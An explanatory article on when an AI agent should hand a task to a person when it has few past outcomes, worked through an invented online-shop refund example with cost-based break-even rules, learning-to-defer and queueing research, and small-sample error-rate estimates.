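# When an AI system should hand a task to a person because it has too few past outcomes

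## The decision to escalate and the problem of missing history

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by reading records, calling software tools and taking actions such as sending a message or issuing a payment. Companies use agents in customer service, document review, programming and other office work, and many have people available to take over some of the tasks. For each task, either the agent's answer or action takes effect, or a person handles the task instead. Passing a task to a person is called escalation.

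*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agentic AI, uses "escalation" to cover an agent's requests for missing information, credentials, approval of an irreversible action, a ruling between conflicting policies, or someone to accept responsibility for a judgment. These requests have a visible trigger, such as a missing password or two conflicting policies. It is harder to write a rule for an agent that has the information, the permissions and an answer, but may be wrong. The obvious guide is how often it has been wrong on similar tasks, but a new kind of task may have no such record.

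### A refund assistant with a gap in its record

In an invented example, a support assistant at an online shop has 10,000 recorded outcomes on ordinary refunds, 200 of them errors. A customer then wants to return a sweater that a relative bought as a gift in another currency. The assistant has no recorded outcomes for this kind of refund. It must decide whether to refund the recipient or the buyer, and which day's exchange rate to use.

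The assistant can pay out at once or escalate to a person. A person costs 4 dollars a task, including the cost of waiting, and gets 1 percent of tasks wrong. A wrong refund costs 80 dollars, whoever makes it. Escalating therefore costs 4.80 dollars a task on average, and acting alone costs the same if the assistant errs on 6 percent of tasks. The assistant errs on 2 percent of ordinary refunds, so it should handle those itself. Nobody knows whether its error rate on foreign gifts is above or below 6 percent.

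An outcome is a record of whether one answer turned out right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this more strictly. It presents READY, Scale AI's procedure for deciding whether an agent is fit for deployment. In READY, a "workflow" is a reusable type of work and a "task instance" is one concrete case. A test fixed in advance scores each instance 1 for success or 0 for failure. Success can require more than a correct final answer, such as following the required procedure. For the shop, sending the right amount to the wrong card scores 0.

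A task class is a group of tasks treated as alike, so that outcomes on some count as evidence about the others. The shop has to choose where its classes begin and end. The sweater refund has 10,000 past outcomes behind it if the class is "refunds", but none if the class is "refunds of gifts bought in another currency". Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many groups, and its probability can differ from group to group. Drawing ever narrower classes doesn't solve the problem, because every task is unique if described in enough detail.

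A cold start is the period when a task class has too few recorded outcomes for a good estimate of the system's error rate. The term comes from research on recommender systems. READY estimates reliability from cases drawn at random from the population of tasks, and during a cold start the shop has hardly any to draw. Its staff could write twenty gift refund cases by hand, which would be better than nothing, but those cases would include only the difficulties the staff thought of.

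Escalation alone does not end a cold start either. If a person simply handles the sweater, the shop learns what the correct refund is but not what the assistant would have done, so it also has to collect the assistant's answer. In a reviewed trial, the assistant proposes a refund and a person approves or corrects it before the shop pays it. In a shadow trial, the assistant's answer has no effect, a person decides independently, and the shop compares the two answers afterwards.

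### New tasks, new versions, new people

The sweater is the simplest kind of cold start, a new task class. A new model version also causes one. If the shop replaces the model inside its assistant, the 10,000 outcomes describe the old model, and the new one may be better on average and still fail where the old one did not. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) warns that an agent that passed red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) at deployment may fail after a model upgrade. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people and agents share, includes an example of a check before an agent gets more freedom. The check collects evidence separately for each agent version.

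Missing history is usually easier to make up for when the model version is new than when the kind of case is new, because the old cases are still available. The shop can run the new model on stored refunds whose correct answers it already has, much as Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on one set of 750 clinical cases. It can't do this for foreign gift refunds because it has none stored.

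The person who receives an escalated task may also lack experience. The 4 dollar cost and 1 percent error rate describe experienced staff on familiar work, and a recent hire handling a foreign gift may be slower and make many more mistakes. If that person gets 10 percent wrong, an escalation costs the shop an average of 12 dollars instead of 4.80, and escalating may be the worse choice even when the assistant is far from perfect. Escalation rules tend to leave this out. READY at least makes it explicit by requiring whoever runs the evaluation to supply a model of the human oversight, along with the reliability target and the costs, but that model may not be based on measurements.

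These gaps can occur together. A shop that upgrades its model the same week it starts selling abroad, with seasonal staff on the support desk, has almost no relevant history for any part of the decision.

### How much history, and how sure about one case

The word "threshold" has two meanings in this field. An observation threshold is the minimum number of recorded outcomes a task class needs before the system may act on it without review. A confidence threshold is the score a single case must exceed for the system to act on it.

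CHAP includes sample code for deciding when to promote an agent and when to review a single result. Shahid and colleagues describe three modes. In shadow mode, the agent's output is only logged. In trial mode, the output can reach its recipient, but a person reviews every result, whatever its confidence score. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines which results are reviewed. To promote an agent to a higher mode, the sample code requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents or policy violations, limits on how often people overrode or rejected the agent's work, and a human sign-off. For single results in production, separate sample code requires a full review of high-criticality work. Other work gets a full review if confidence is below 0.70, a spot check if it is between 0.70 and 0.85, and occasional sampling or no review if it is higher.

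Shahid and colleagues offer both pieces of code as illustrations. They give no derivation for the 0.70 and 0.85, and they leave each organisation to set the minimum number of tasks.

Suppose the shop uses a confidence threshold of 0.94, which is 1 minus the 6 percent error rate, and an observation threshold anywhere between 1 and 10,000. A customer asks for an ordinary refund and gives an order number that matches two purchases. The class easily passes the observation threshold, but the assistant's score for this case is 0.60, so the case fails the confidence threshold and goes to a person. In the sweater case, the assistant finds nothing odd in the request and produces a score of 0.97, which passes the confidence threshold, but the class has no outcomes and fails the observation threshold.

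The 0.97 score can't replace the missing history, because the shop has no past cases of foreign gifts to check it against. For ordinary refunds, the shop could look up how many past cases with that score turned out right.

Even when the record for a class is good, the scores may be poor. In the clinical case study, Chatrath and colleagues compared two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone: GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To qualify at a reliability of 76 percent with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5 needed less review because the oversight policy was better at picking out which of its cases needed a person.

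### Where the probability comes from

Much published guidance on escalation reduces this to one rule, which is to escalate if the probability of success is below a threshold. Roitman's version also has the agent escalate if the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The rule is sensible, but the passage defines the threshold without defining the probability, and the shop has no history from which to estimate it. A sample prompt elsewhere in the book tells the agent to escalate if its confidence is too low, which suggests that the probability is the model's own estimate. Roitman also lists tasks outside a defined scope as grounds for escalation. That would cover the sweater if somebody had defined the scope narrowly enough.

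*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need to contact people, has a similar trigger. The agent asks a human when its confidence score for the next planned action drops below a preset value. The accompanying formula uses the probability of the action given the agent's current state. Read literally, this measures how strongly the agent favours the action, which may differ from how likely the action is to be right. An assistant that always converts at the purchase-day rate would give that step a probability near 1, even if the shop's policy were to use the rate on the day of the return.

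DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that the rule has a single best threshold, set by the costs, provided that the system's probabilities are calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that the system is right in 90 percent of the cases to which it gives a 90 percent probability of being right. If the estimates are systematically too high or too low, the expected cost rises.

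The researchers then tested eight language models with and without a record of past outcomes. Each model predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either let the prediction stand or escalated. Most runs included a line of evidence, for example that 91 percent of applications with a credit score above 700 had been approved. When the researchers left that line out, they could infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. That estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent.

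A model trained to do the calculation properly gave the more telling result for a cold start. It read the accuracy from the line of evidence, worked out the expected cost of acting, and chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of data absent from its training. Without the line, correct choices fell to about 84 percent, and the model made up accuracy figures to use in the calculation. The models tested were mostly small or older, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Still, this model could reason about costs and failed because it had no real accuracy figure to use.

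### What further outcomes would settle

Collecting more outcomes would remove only some of the shop's uncertainty. It can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail may feel as uncertain as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary can answer the first question, while no amount of studying coins can answer the second. The paper also repeats an example about a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or give 20 percent as a best guess from little data.

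Ordinary refunds are like the forecaster's firm 50 percent. The shop is fairly sure the error rate is near 2 percent, and another 10,000 outcomes would barely change that estimate or the roughly 2 percent chance that the next refund goes wrong. For foreign gifts, the error rate might be 1 percent or 40 percent, and more outcomes would narrow that range.

Whether an uncertainty is reducible depends, though, on what the system can do besides wait for data. Suppose a customer with two sweaters on one order writes "please refund the sweater". No number of past refunds will show which one the customer means, but asking will. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that "reducible" depends on what one holds fixed, since an extra piece of information about each case can separate cases that looked identical before. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division breaks down for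 agents in conversation, because an ambiguity classed as irreducible becomes reducible once the agent may ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the distinction as a guide to action, recommending clarification for an ambiguous request and looking up the answer or deferring for a missing fact. That seems more useful for the shop, because a support worker can't tell which sweater the customer means either, and escalating the request would spend 4 dollars on someone who would have to write back to the customer.

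Kirchhof and colleagues also show how far the definitions disagree. Suppose a learner has narrowed a yes-or-no question to two possibilities, that the answer is always yes or that it is always no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum by one common definition, because the two possibilities contradict each other completely, but close to zero by another, because only two are left. The shop could be in this position if the assistant either applies the right exchange-rate rule every time or never does. Checking one refund would then be enough to find out which. If the errors came instead from many small oddities, each affecting a few cases, the shop might have to check hundreds. It cannot tell which situation it is in from the number of missing outcomes.

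Statisticians have two main ways of stating what is known about an error rate at a given moment. One begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates before any outcomes come in. The shop's manager might put most of the weight between 1 and 5 percent, because gift refunds resemble ordinary ones, and keep some on 30 percent or more in case the assistant misreads the currency rule. As outcomes arrive, the weight shifts toward error rates that fit them, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. After three outcomes, the posterior still depends mostly on the manager's prior, but after 10,000, any reasonable prior leads to nearly the same posterior.

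The other way is to use an upper bound on the error rate, which requires no opinion about likely error rates. The upper bound is the highest rate that the observed outcomes do not rule out at a stated confidence level. For ordinary refunds, with 200 errors in 10,000, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is a little under 2.3 percent, well below 6 percent. For foreign gifts it is 100 percent, because there are no outcomes to rule out any rate. A shop that uses the upper bound will therefore escalate the sweater refund. A shop that uses a prior may pay out at once if the average error rate under that prior is below 6 percent, even though it has seen no foreign gift refunds either.

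## The cost of an error against the cost of asking

If the shop knew how often the assistant gets foreign gifts wrong, it could settle the sweater refund with a short calculation. Let e be the assistant's error rate on a class of tasks, L the cost of an error, c the cost of having a person handle one task, and h the person's own error rate. Acting costs eL per task on average. Escalating costs c + hL, because the shop pays for the person's time and still bears the person's mistakes. The assistant should escalate when eL is greater than c + hL. Dividing both sides by L gives

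e > h + c/L

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. With the shop's figures, 1 percent plus 4/80 gives the same 6 percent as before.

Another way to apply the rule is to calculate the cost of avoiding one error. Out of 100 ordinary refunds, the assistant gets two wrong and a person gets one wrong. Escalating all 100 would cost 400 dollars and prevent one 80 dollar mistake. If the assistant got 10 wrong in 100, the same 400 dollars would prevent nine mistakes that would have cost 720 dollars in total.

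### From unreadable characters to fallible experts

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Poor printing and electrical noise made some characters hard to identify, and a machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory, where the designer assigns a cost to each outcome and looks for the machine with the lowest expected cost. Highleyman (1962), who credits Chow with the general solution, gives a version with one cost for misreading a character, a lower cost for rejecting it, and no cost for reading it correctly. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) states the resulting rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss on a case exceeds the cost of rejecting it.

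At the shop's prices, a machine of this kind should reject any character that it has more than a 5 percent chance of misreading. The threshold is 5 percent rather than 6 because rejecting a character always costs 4 dollars and nobody misreads it afterwards.

Chow also considered a different goal, the lowest error rate for a given share of rejections. This suits an office that can't quantify the harm of an error but knows how many cases its staff can review. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) later worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other under the best rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

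In learning to defer, a system learns both to make predictions and to recognise which cases to leave to an expert. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) replaced the fixed cost of rejection with the cost of passing the case to a particular expert, who may also be wrong. If all errors cost the same and asking costs nothing, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag also allow an added cost for each question, in which case the system should defer when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than c/L. This is the shop's rule. If the expert has a constant cost and makes no errors, the rule becomes Chow's.

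Their comparison is between two probabilities for the same case, so both h and e can vary from case to case. The expert may have information the classifier lacks. A support worker who can phone the customer may find a confusing gift refund easy, and the 1 percent average is then a poor guide to that refund.

Mozannar and Sontag also show that what a classifier should learn sometimes depends on who takes the cases it passes on. In their toy example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier can only separate labels with a straight line. A classifier trained by itself on everyone will probably do badly on both groups, but one trained together with the deferral rule learns the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. A shop that buys a finished model can do little of this kind of training, but it can choose which kinds of refund to write detailed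 instructions for.

### When asking makes things worse

The break-even rate changes a good deal with the inputs. Each row of this table after the first changes one of the shop's figures.

| Situation | Error cost L | Escalation cost c | Person's error rate h | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's usual figures | $80 | $4 | 1% | 6% |
| Cheaper errors | $20 | $4 | 1% | 21% |
| More expensive errors | $400 | $4 | 1% | 2% |
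| A person who needs only a moment | $80 | $1 | 1% | 2.25% |
| A specialist | $80 | $12 | 1% | 16% |
| A recent hire | $80 | $4 | 10% | 15% |

If a wrong refund cost 400 dollars, the break-even rate would equal the assistant's 2 percent error rate on ordinary refunds, and the shop would have no reason to prefer either option for them. The break-even rate never falls below h, however large L becomes. A very costly error therefore justifies looking for someone more reliable than the assistant, but not handing the task to someone less reliable. If an error costs no more than asking does, the shop should never ask.

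When the assistant's error rate is between h and the break-even rate, escalating reduces errors but loses money. If the assistant gets 4 percent of a class wrong, escalating 100 tasks prevents three errors, which saves 240 dollars in total, but costs 400 dollars. A manager who looks only at the error count will think this was a success. When the assistant's error rate is below h, escalating adds both errors and costs. This would happen if the assistant got 8 percent of foreign gifts wrong and the recent hire got 10 percent wrong.

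A company can also ask too little. Salesforce, which sells AI customer service agents and uses them for its own support, at first celebrated passing only 1 percent of conversations to people. According to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load*, it later raised the share to 5 percent to improve outcomes for customers. The 1 percent had looked like an achievement because a company sees the cost of an escalation at once but may never learn that a customer left with a wrong answer.

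### Errors that someone catches, and errors of very different sizes

The L in the rule is the loss that remains after the shop's other safeguards. Suppose an employee reviews the day's refunds every evening and stops three out of four wrong ones before the money leaves, and each correction costs 8 dollars. An error then costs 26 dollars on average (a quarter of 80 plus three quarters of 8), and the break-even rate rises to about 16 percent. The assistant should therefore handle foreign gifts alone even if it gets one in seven wrong.

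That holds only if the evening check catches errors on foreign gifts as often as other errors. An employee who compares each refund with the price on the order will notice a wrong amount on a domestic order, but won't notice that the assistant used the wrong day's exchange rate or paid the buyer instead of the recipient. If the check misses all such errors, L is 80 dollars again for this class and the break-even rate is 6 percent. People design checks around errors they have seen, so the shop should be cautious about relying on them for a new class.

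The break-even rate also depends on whose refunds the employee checks. The 16 percent figure applies if the employee checks refunds by staff as well as the assistant's. If the employee checks only the assistant's refunds, a person's mistake still costs 80 dollars, and the break-even rate is 4.80/26, or about 18 percent.

Using one break-even rate for every task can also be a mistake when the cost of an error varies widely. Suppose 5 percent of refunds are for bulk orders, where a mistake costs 1,220 dollars, and a mistake on any other refund costs 20. The assistant gets 5 percent wrong in both groups. The average error still costs 80 dollars and the break-even rate is still 6 percent, so a shop that treats all refunds alike will let the assistant handle them all, at an average cost of 4 dollars a task. But the shop can see the size of an order in advance. If it treats bulk orders separately,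 the break-even rate is about 1.3 percent for them and 21 percent for the rest. A person then handles the bulk orders, the assistant handles the rest, and the average cost falls by more than half, to 1.76 dollars a task.

If the shop can't tell from a request whether an error would be expensive, it has to use the 80 dollar average, which it may not know for a long time. There is about a 36 percent chance that none of the first 20 errors will be expensive. A shop that has only seen 20 dollar errors would set its break-even rate at 21 percent. Even a correct average is a poor guide when a single loss could be too large to recover from.

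### What waiting adds to the price

A fixed price of 4 dollars also assumes that a person is free when the assistant asks. According to Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026), agents on the company's platform passed a steady 32 percent of customer service chats to people from February 2025 to April 2026. The data cover only businesses that had agents running in every month of that period, so they would leave out a company that tried agents and gave up. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition* reports that the share of service sessions handled by agents rose more than 170-fold over five quarters. If the escalation rate stays the same, the number of escalated chats grows as fast as the number of chats that agents take on. Some of those chats would have gone to staff anyway, but the staff who receive them still have limited time.

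In the simplest model of a queue, delays grow faster and faster as those hours fill up. One person handles an average of 10 tasks an hour, in the order they arrive. Tasks arrive at random and vary in length. The mean time from arrival to completion, in hours, is 1 divided by (10 minus the average number of arrivals per hour). At 8 arrivals an hour, a task takes half an hour on average. At 9.5 it takes two hours, although the person still has nothing to do 5 percent of the time. Tasks pile up during busy spells, and a person with little spare time takes a long while to clear them. At 10 arrivals an hour or more, the backlog keeps growing.

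Escalating a task delays other tasks as well as the task itself. At 8 arrivals an hour, one more task adds two and a half hours of customer time in total, with half an hour for its own customer and two hours spread across the others. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it adds 40 hours, 38 of them for other customers.

Suppose the shop's 4-dollar cost per escalation consists of 3 dollars for the person's work and 40 cents for each hour of customer time. At 8 arrivals an hour, the delay costs 1 dollar and the break-even rate is 6 percent, as before. At 9.5 arrivals, the delay costs 16 dollars, so an escalation costs 19 dollars and the break-even rate is almost 25 percent. A shop that counted only each task's own delay would get 5 percent in the first case and 5.75 percent in the second, so it would see almost no reason to escalate less.

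New task classes often arrive together, such as when the shop starts selling abroad. Suppose three arrive, each with one task every two hours, and the assistant gets 10 percent of the tasks in each class wrong. The support worker already has 8 tasks an hour. Escalating just one new class costs 4.33 dollars a task, including the extra delay for everyone. Its break-even error rate is 6.4 percent, below the assistant's 10 percent, so the shop should escalate it. If the other two classes already go to the support worker, escalating the third costs 11 dollars a task and its break-even rate rises to almost 15 percent. The shop should therefore leave any one of the three to the assistant. A shop that judged each class separately would escalate all three and push the mean completion time to two hours. A second person sharing the queue would cut that to about eight minutes, but few shops can find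 one for a single busy afternoon.

### Rules that respond to the backlog

The shop can adjust its break-even rate to the current queue instead of using one rate all day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a model in which a language model answers each query and reports a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the query to a group of experts. Each wrong answer accepted, each review, and each period a query spends waiting has a cost. The best policy defers a query when the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the review fee plus the cost of all the later delay that one more query will cause. This is the c/L rule with a different c for each queue length. As the backlog grows, the system accepts answers that it would have sent to an expert when the queue was shorter.

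In the paper's main experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each period of waiting 0.03, and the experts finish a query in 35 percent of periods. If asking always cost 0.25, the break-even error rate would be 25 percent. The paper's formula for the strictest threshold gives about 31 percent, even when no queries are waiting.

The system in this model has to learn from the experts' reviews how accurate the answers are at each confidence level. Saketos and colleagues measure regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the accuracies from the start. They prove that in the worst case their method's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so the extra loss per query shrinks over time, and that no method can do much better. They also simulated 100,000 queries using small Qwen models' answers to mathematics and medical exam questions, with confidence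 measured as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On mathematics, a policy that treated this share as the probability of a correct answer was competitive with the learning method, but on the medical questions its regret was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning variant. In separate tests, a policy that took account of the queue generally did far better than policies that ignored it, except when the experts cleared each query before the next one came in.

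Content moderation has a more extreme shortage of people. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harm. The system removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers.

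Lykouris and Weng object to this for two reasons. A post near the middle may belong to a type that is nearly always mildly harmful, so a reviewer would learn little, while a type that looks harmless on average may include a few very harmful posts. The thresholds also stay the same when posts surge or reviewers go home. Their rule estimates the loss a review could avoid and compares it with the congestion the review would cause, using the number of similar posts already waiting. A post goes to review only if the avoidable loss is larger.

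The proof compares this rule with a benchmark with limited review capacity. If posts remain visible 100 times as long, the gap to the benchmark can grow 100-fold for a platform that relies only on the AI or sends everything to reviewers. Under the new rule, the guarantee worsens only about 10-fold, and no deterministic policy can improve on that growth in general. The AI's first decision on a post stands until a reviewer reaches it, so a delay does harm only if that decision was wrong, whereas a shop customer waiting for a refund is worse off either way.

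### When a person can take only a fixed share

Some organisations would rather decide how much work people get than put a price on their time. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) give each worker, whether a person or a model, a target share of all tasks and look for the assignment with the highest accuracy. In that assignment, each worker has a shadow price, which represents how scarce their capacity is, and each task goes to the worker with the highest expected accuracy minus shadow price.

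If the shop's staff can take 5 percent of refunds, they should get the 5 percent on which the assistant's error rate exceeds theirs by the most. If the smallest gap among those refunds is 12 percentage points, the break-even rate is h plus 12 points. The 12 points, which depend on staffing, replace c/L, much as Chow's alternative goal fixed the share of rejections instead of the penalty for each one.

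Nobody knows the shadow prices in advance, so Wu and colleagues approximate them with a counter for each worker. The counter goes up when the worker gets a task and down when others do, and a high counter makes the next assignment to that worker less likely. They tested the method on pairs of classifiers, pairs of language models, and a human annotator paired with an image classifier. At every division of work they tried, it made fewer errors than assigning tasks at random in the same proportions. It didn't always beat the better worker acting alone, because the division of work sometimes forced it to use the weaker one.

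The method is of limited use to the shop. In the main model, the shares of tasks add up to 100 percent, so staff receive their share even if the assistant is better at every task. The method also receives the right answer immediately after each task, whether staff or the assistant handled it, but a shop that pays out a refund may hear about a mistake weeks later or not at all.

### Asking a question instead of passing on the task

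An assistant stuck on the sweater refund may only need to find out which day's exchange rate to use, rather than hand over the whole task. The rule could be in an old policy memo, or the manager may be the only one who knows it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that each lack one piece of information and share one person they can ask. In each period an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait, and it can submit its question at any point. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each delay, search, interruption and answer carries a penalty.

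Each failed search makes it more likely that the information isn't in the records. In one example, there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to about 21 percent after one failure, 8 percent after three, and 2 percent after five.

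Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left can follow two thresholds on the number of failed searches. It uses one to decide when to ask, and the other to decide when to stop searching if it has already asked and the person is not available. In the example, a search costs 0.1. Once the agent has asked, a successful search saves 3, which is 1 for the answer plus 2 for the expected wait. Searching is therefore worthwhile while its chance of success is above one in thirty, so the agent stops after five failures.

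When the agent should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. At a cost of 3 it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. At 60, it searches longer before asking than it would after asking, because a successful search can still prevent the interruption.

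An agent that has other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer but not while it searches. In one example with a single unit of work left, the agent's best first move changes from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would count the extra asking as a fault.

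When several agents have questions for a person, the right order for answering them depends on all the tasks. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the person is always available. Task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't there. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives whose answer is certainly not in the records, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free to help with the third task. A score calculated for each task separately can't give the right order in both situations.

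One paper proposes a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, and counts that delay as part of the cost of the decision that causes it. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. Most of this gain came from weighing searches against questions. A version that ignored the delay to other tasks was only 1.2 percent above the lowest possible cost on average, though it was 21 percent above in the worst case. Accounting for the delay mattered more in larger groups, and with 48 tasks it reduced the cost by about 12 percent.

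Wang and colleagues also had language model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a scripted person to answer their questions. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method saved an average of 11 percent compared with the version that ignored delay to others. This average is uncertain because each setting had only ten sets of tasks and the standard deviation was 27 percent, but the model had predicted a similar saving of 9 percent. When the person was always available, the method saved 2 percent or nothing.

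These results account for the cost of asking but not the cost of an error, because agents in the model never act on a guess, and every answer and successful search is correct. A refund assistant can always guess an exchange rate, and the model can't show when that would be acceptable.

Saketos and colleagues include errors by the system, as do Lykouris and Weng, but they too assume that the person is always right. Setting the person's error rate, h, to zero lowers the break-even rate only from 6 to 5 percent for the shop's experienced staff, but from 15 to 5 percent for the recent hire. The shop would then escalate many tasks to the recent hire that it should leave to the system. Mozannar and Sontag allow for mistakes by people, as do Wu and colleagues, but their models leave out waiting time. None of these models covers a support worker who has 20 tasks in the queue and starts to hurry,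 so that h rises along with c.

A long queue can also prolong a cold start. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system learns whether an answer was right only after it defers the query and an expert deals with it. If the shop responds to a backlog by letting the assistant handle foreign gifts alone, it shortens the queue but stops collecting the outcomes it could use to estimate the assistant's error rate.

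## What a few outcomes show about an error rate

To use the break-even rate, the shop needs an estimate of e for foreign gifts. Suppose the support worker has reviewed ten trials and approved all ten refunds as the assistant proposed them. The observed error rate is 0 percent. From the same ten outcomes, a statistician could also report that the error rate is at most 25.9 percent with 95 percent confidence, that the next refund has an 8.3 percent chance of being wrong, or that it has a 4.5 percent chance. Each number is a correct answer to a different question, but two are below the 6 percent break-even rate and two are above it.

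### The observed rate and the upper bound

The 0 percent error rate describes only the ten refunds. An assistant that gets 5 percent of foreign gifts wrong would still get ten in a row right about 60 percent of the time, and one that gets 20 percent wrong would do so about 11 percent of the time. The rate could also be zero because nobody noticed the mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, advises them to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were.

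The usual margin of error, 1.96 times √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), is no help when no errors have been observed, because it is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using this formula for small tests of language models because a model that answers every question correctly gets an interval with no width, as if its accuracy were certain. The formula can also be unreliable with larger samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5 percent, the formula's 95 percent interval contains it 94.5 percent of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2 percent of the time with 592. Coverage drops because, at 592, the interval for a sample with exactly one error ends just short of 0.5 percent.

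To find the upper bound, the shop can ask how high the error rate could be before ten correct refunds in a row become implausible. If the refunds are independent, the chance of ten in a row is (1 − e)^10. Setting this to 5 percent gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9 percent

If a system's error rate were above about 26 percent, ten outcomes without an error would occur less than 5 percent of the time. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates this upper bound as 3/n, where n is the number of outcomes. It gives 30 percent for ten outcomes and becomes more accurate as n grows.

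The 25.9 percent is an upper bound on the error rate. A manager who reads it as an estimate will budget for 26 wrong refunds in every 100, which the ten outcomes give no reason to expect. The 95 percent means that if the shop repeated the ten trials many times, at least 95 percent of the bounds it calculated would be at or above the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often mistake this for a probability about the particular case, here a 95 percent chance that the error rate is below 25.9 percent. Calculating that probability would require a prior.

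The 25.9 percent figure is the upper limit of the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. The more common two-sided interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of missing the true error rate at each end, so its upper limit after ten outcomes without an error is 30.8 percent. If the record contains errors, the upper limit is the error rate at which the probability of seeing that many or fewer equals the allowed chance of a miss. The method always meets its stated confidence level but often exceeds it by a wide margin, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" for most practical uses.

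The Wilson interval is approximate. It contains every rate e for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of e. The standard error is calculated from e itself, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point when the observed rate is zero. After n outcomes with no errors, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a two-sided interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. After ten such outcomes, the upper limit is 27.8 percent for the two-sided interval and 21.3 percent for the one-sided bound.

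For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or one based on a prior, and Bowyer and colleagues give similar advice for small tests of language models. These recommendations are for two-sided intervals, but the shop only needs to know whether the error rate is too high. The Wilson bound is slightly too lenient for that purpose. It falls below 6 percent after 43 clean outcomes, although a class with an error rate of exactly 6 percent has a 7 percent chance of producing 43 in a row.

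### The chance that the next refund is wrong

To say how likely the next refund is to be wrong, the shop has to start from a prior, as Bayesian statistics does. The most convenient priors for an error rate are beta distributions, written Beta(a, b), because updating them takes only addition. After r errors in n outcomes, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The average error rate under this posterior, which is also the probability that the next task goes wrong, is

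(a + r)/(a + b + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of *a* errors in *a* + *b* tasks. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial update, because the number of errors in *n* independent tasks with a fixed error rate follows a binomial distribution.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After ten correct refunds, it gives an estimated error rate of 1/12, or 8.3 percent. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight near 0 and near 100 percent. Ten correct refunds nearly eliminate the weight near 100 percent but leave the weight near 0, so the estimate is lower, at 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent.

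The 8.3 percent is the average of the possible error rates under the uniform prior, not the most likely one. After ten clean outcomes, the most likely rate is 0, and there is a 49 percent chance that the rate is below 6 percent. The average is higher because much higher rates remain possible.

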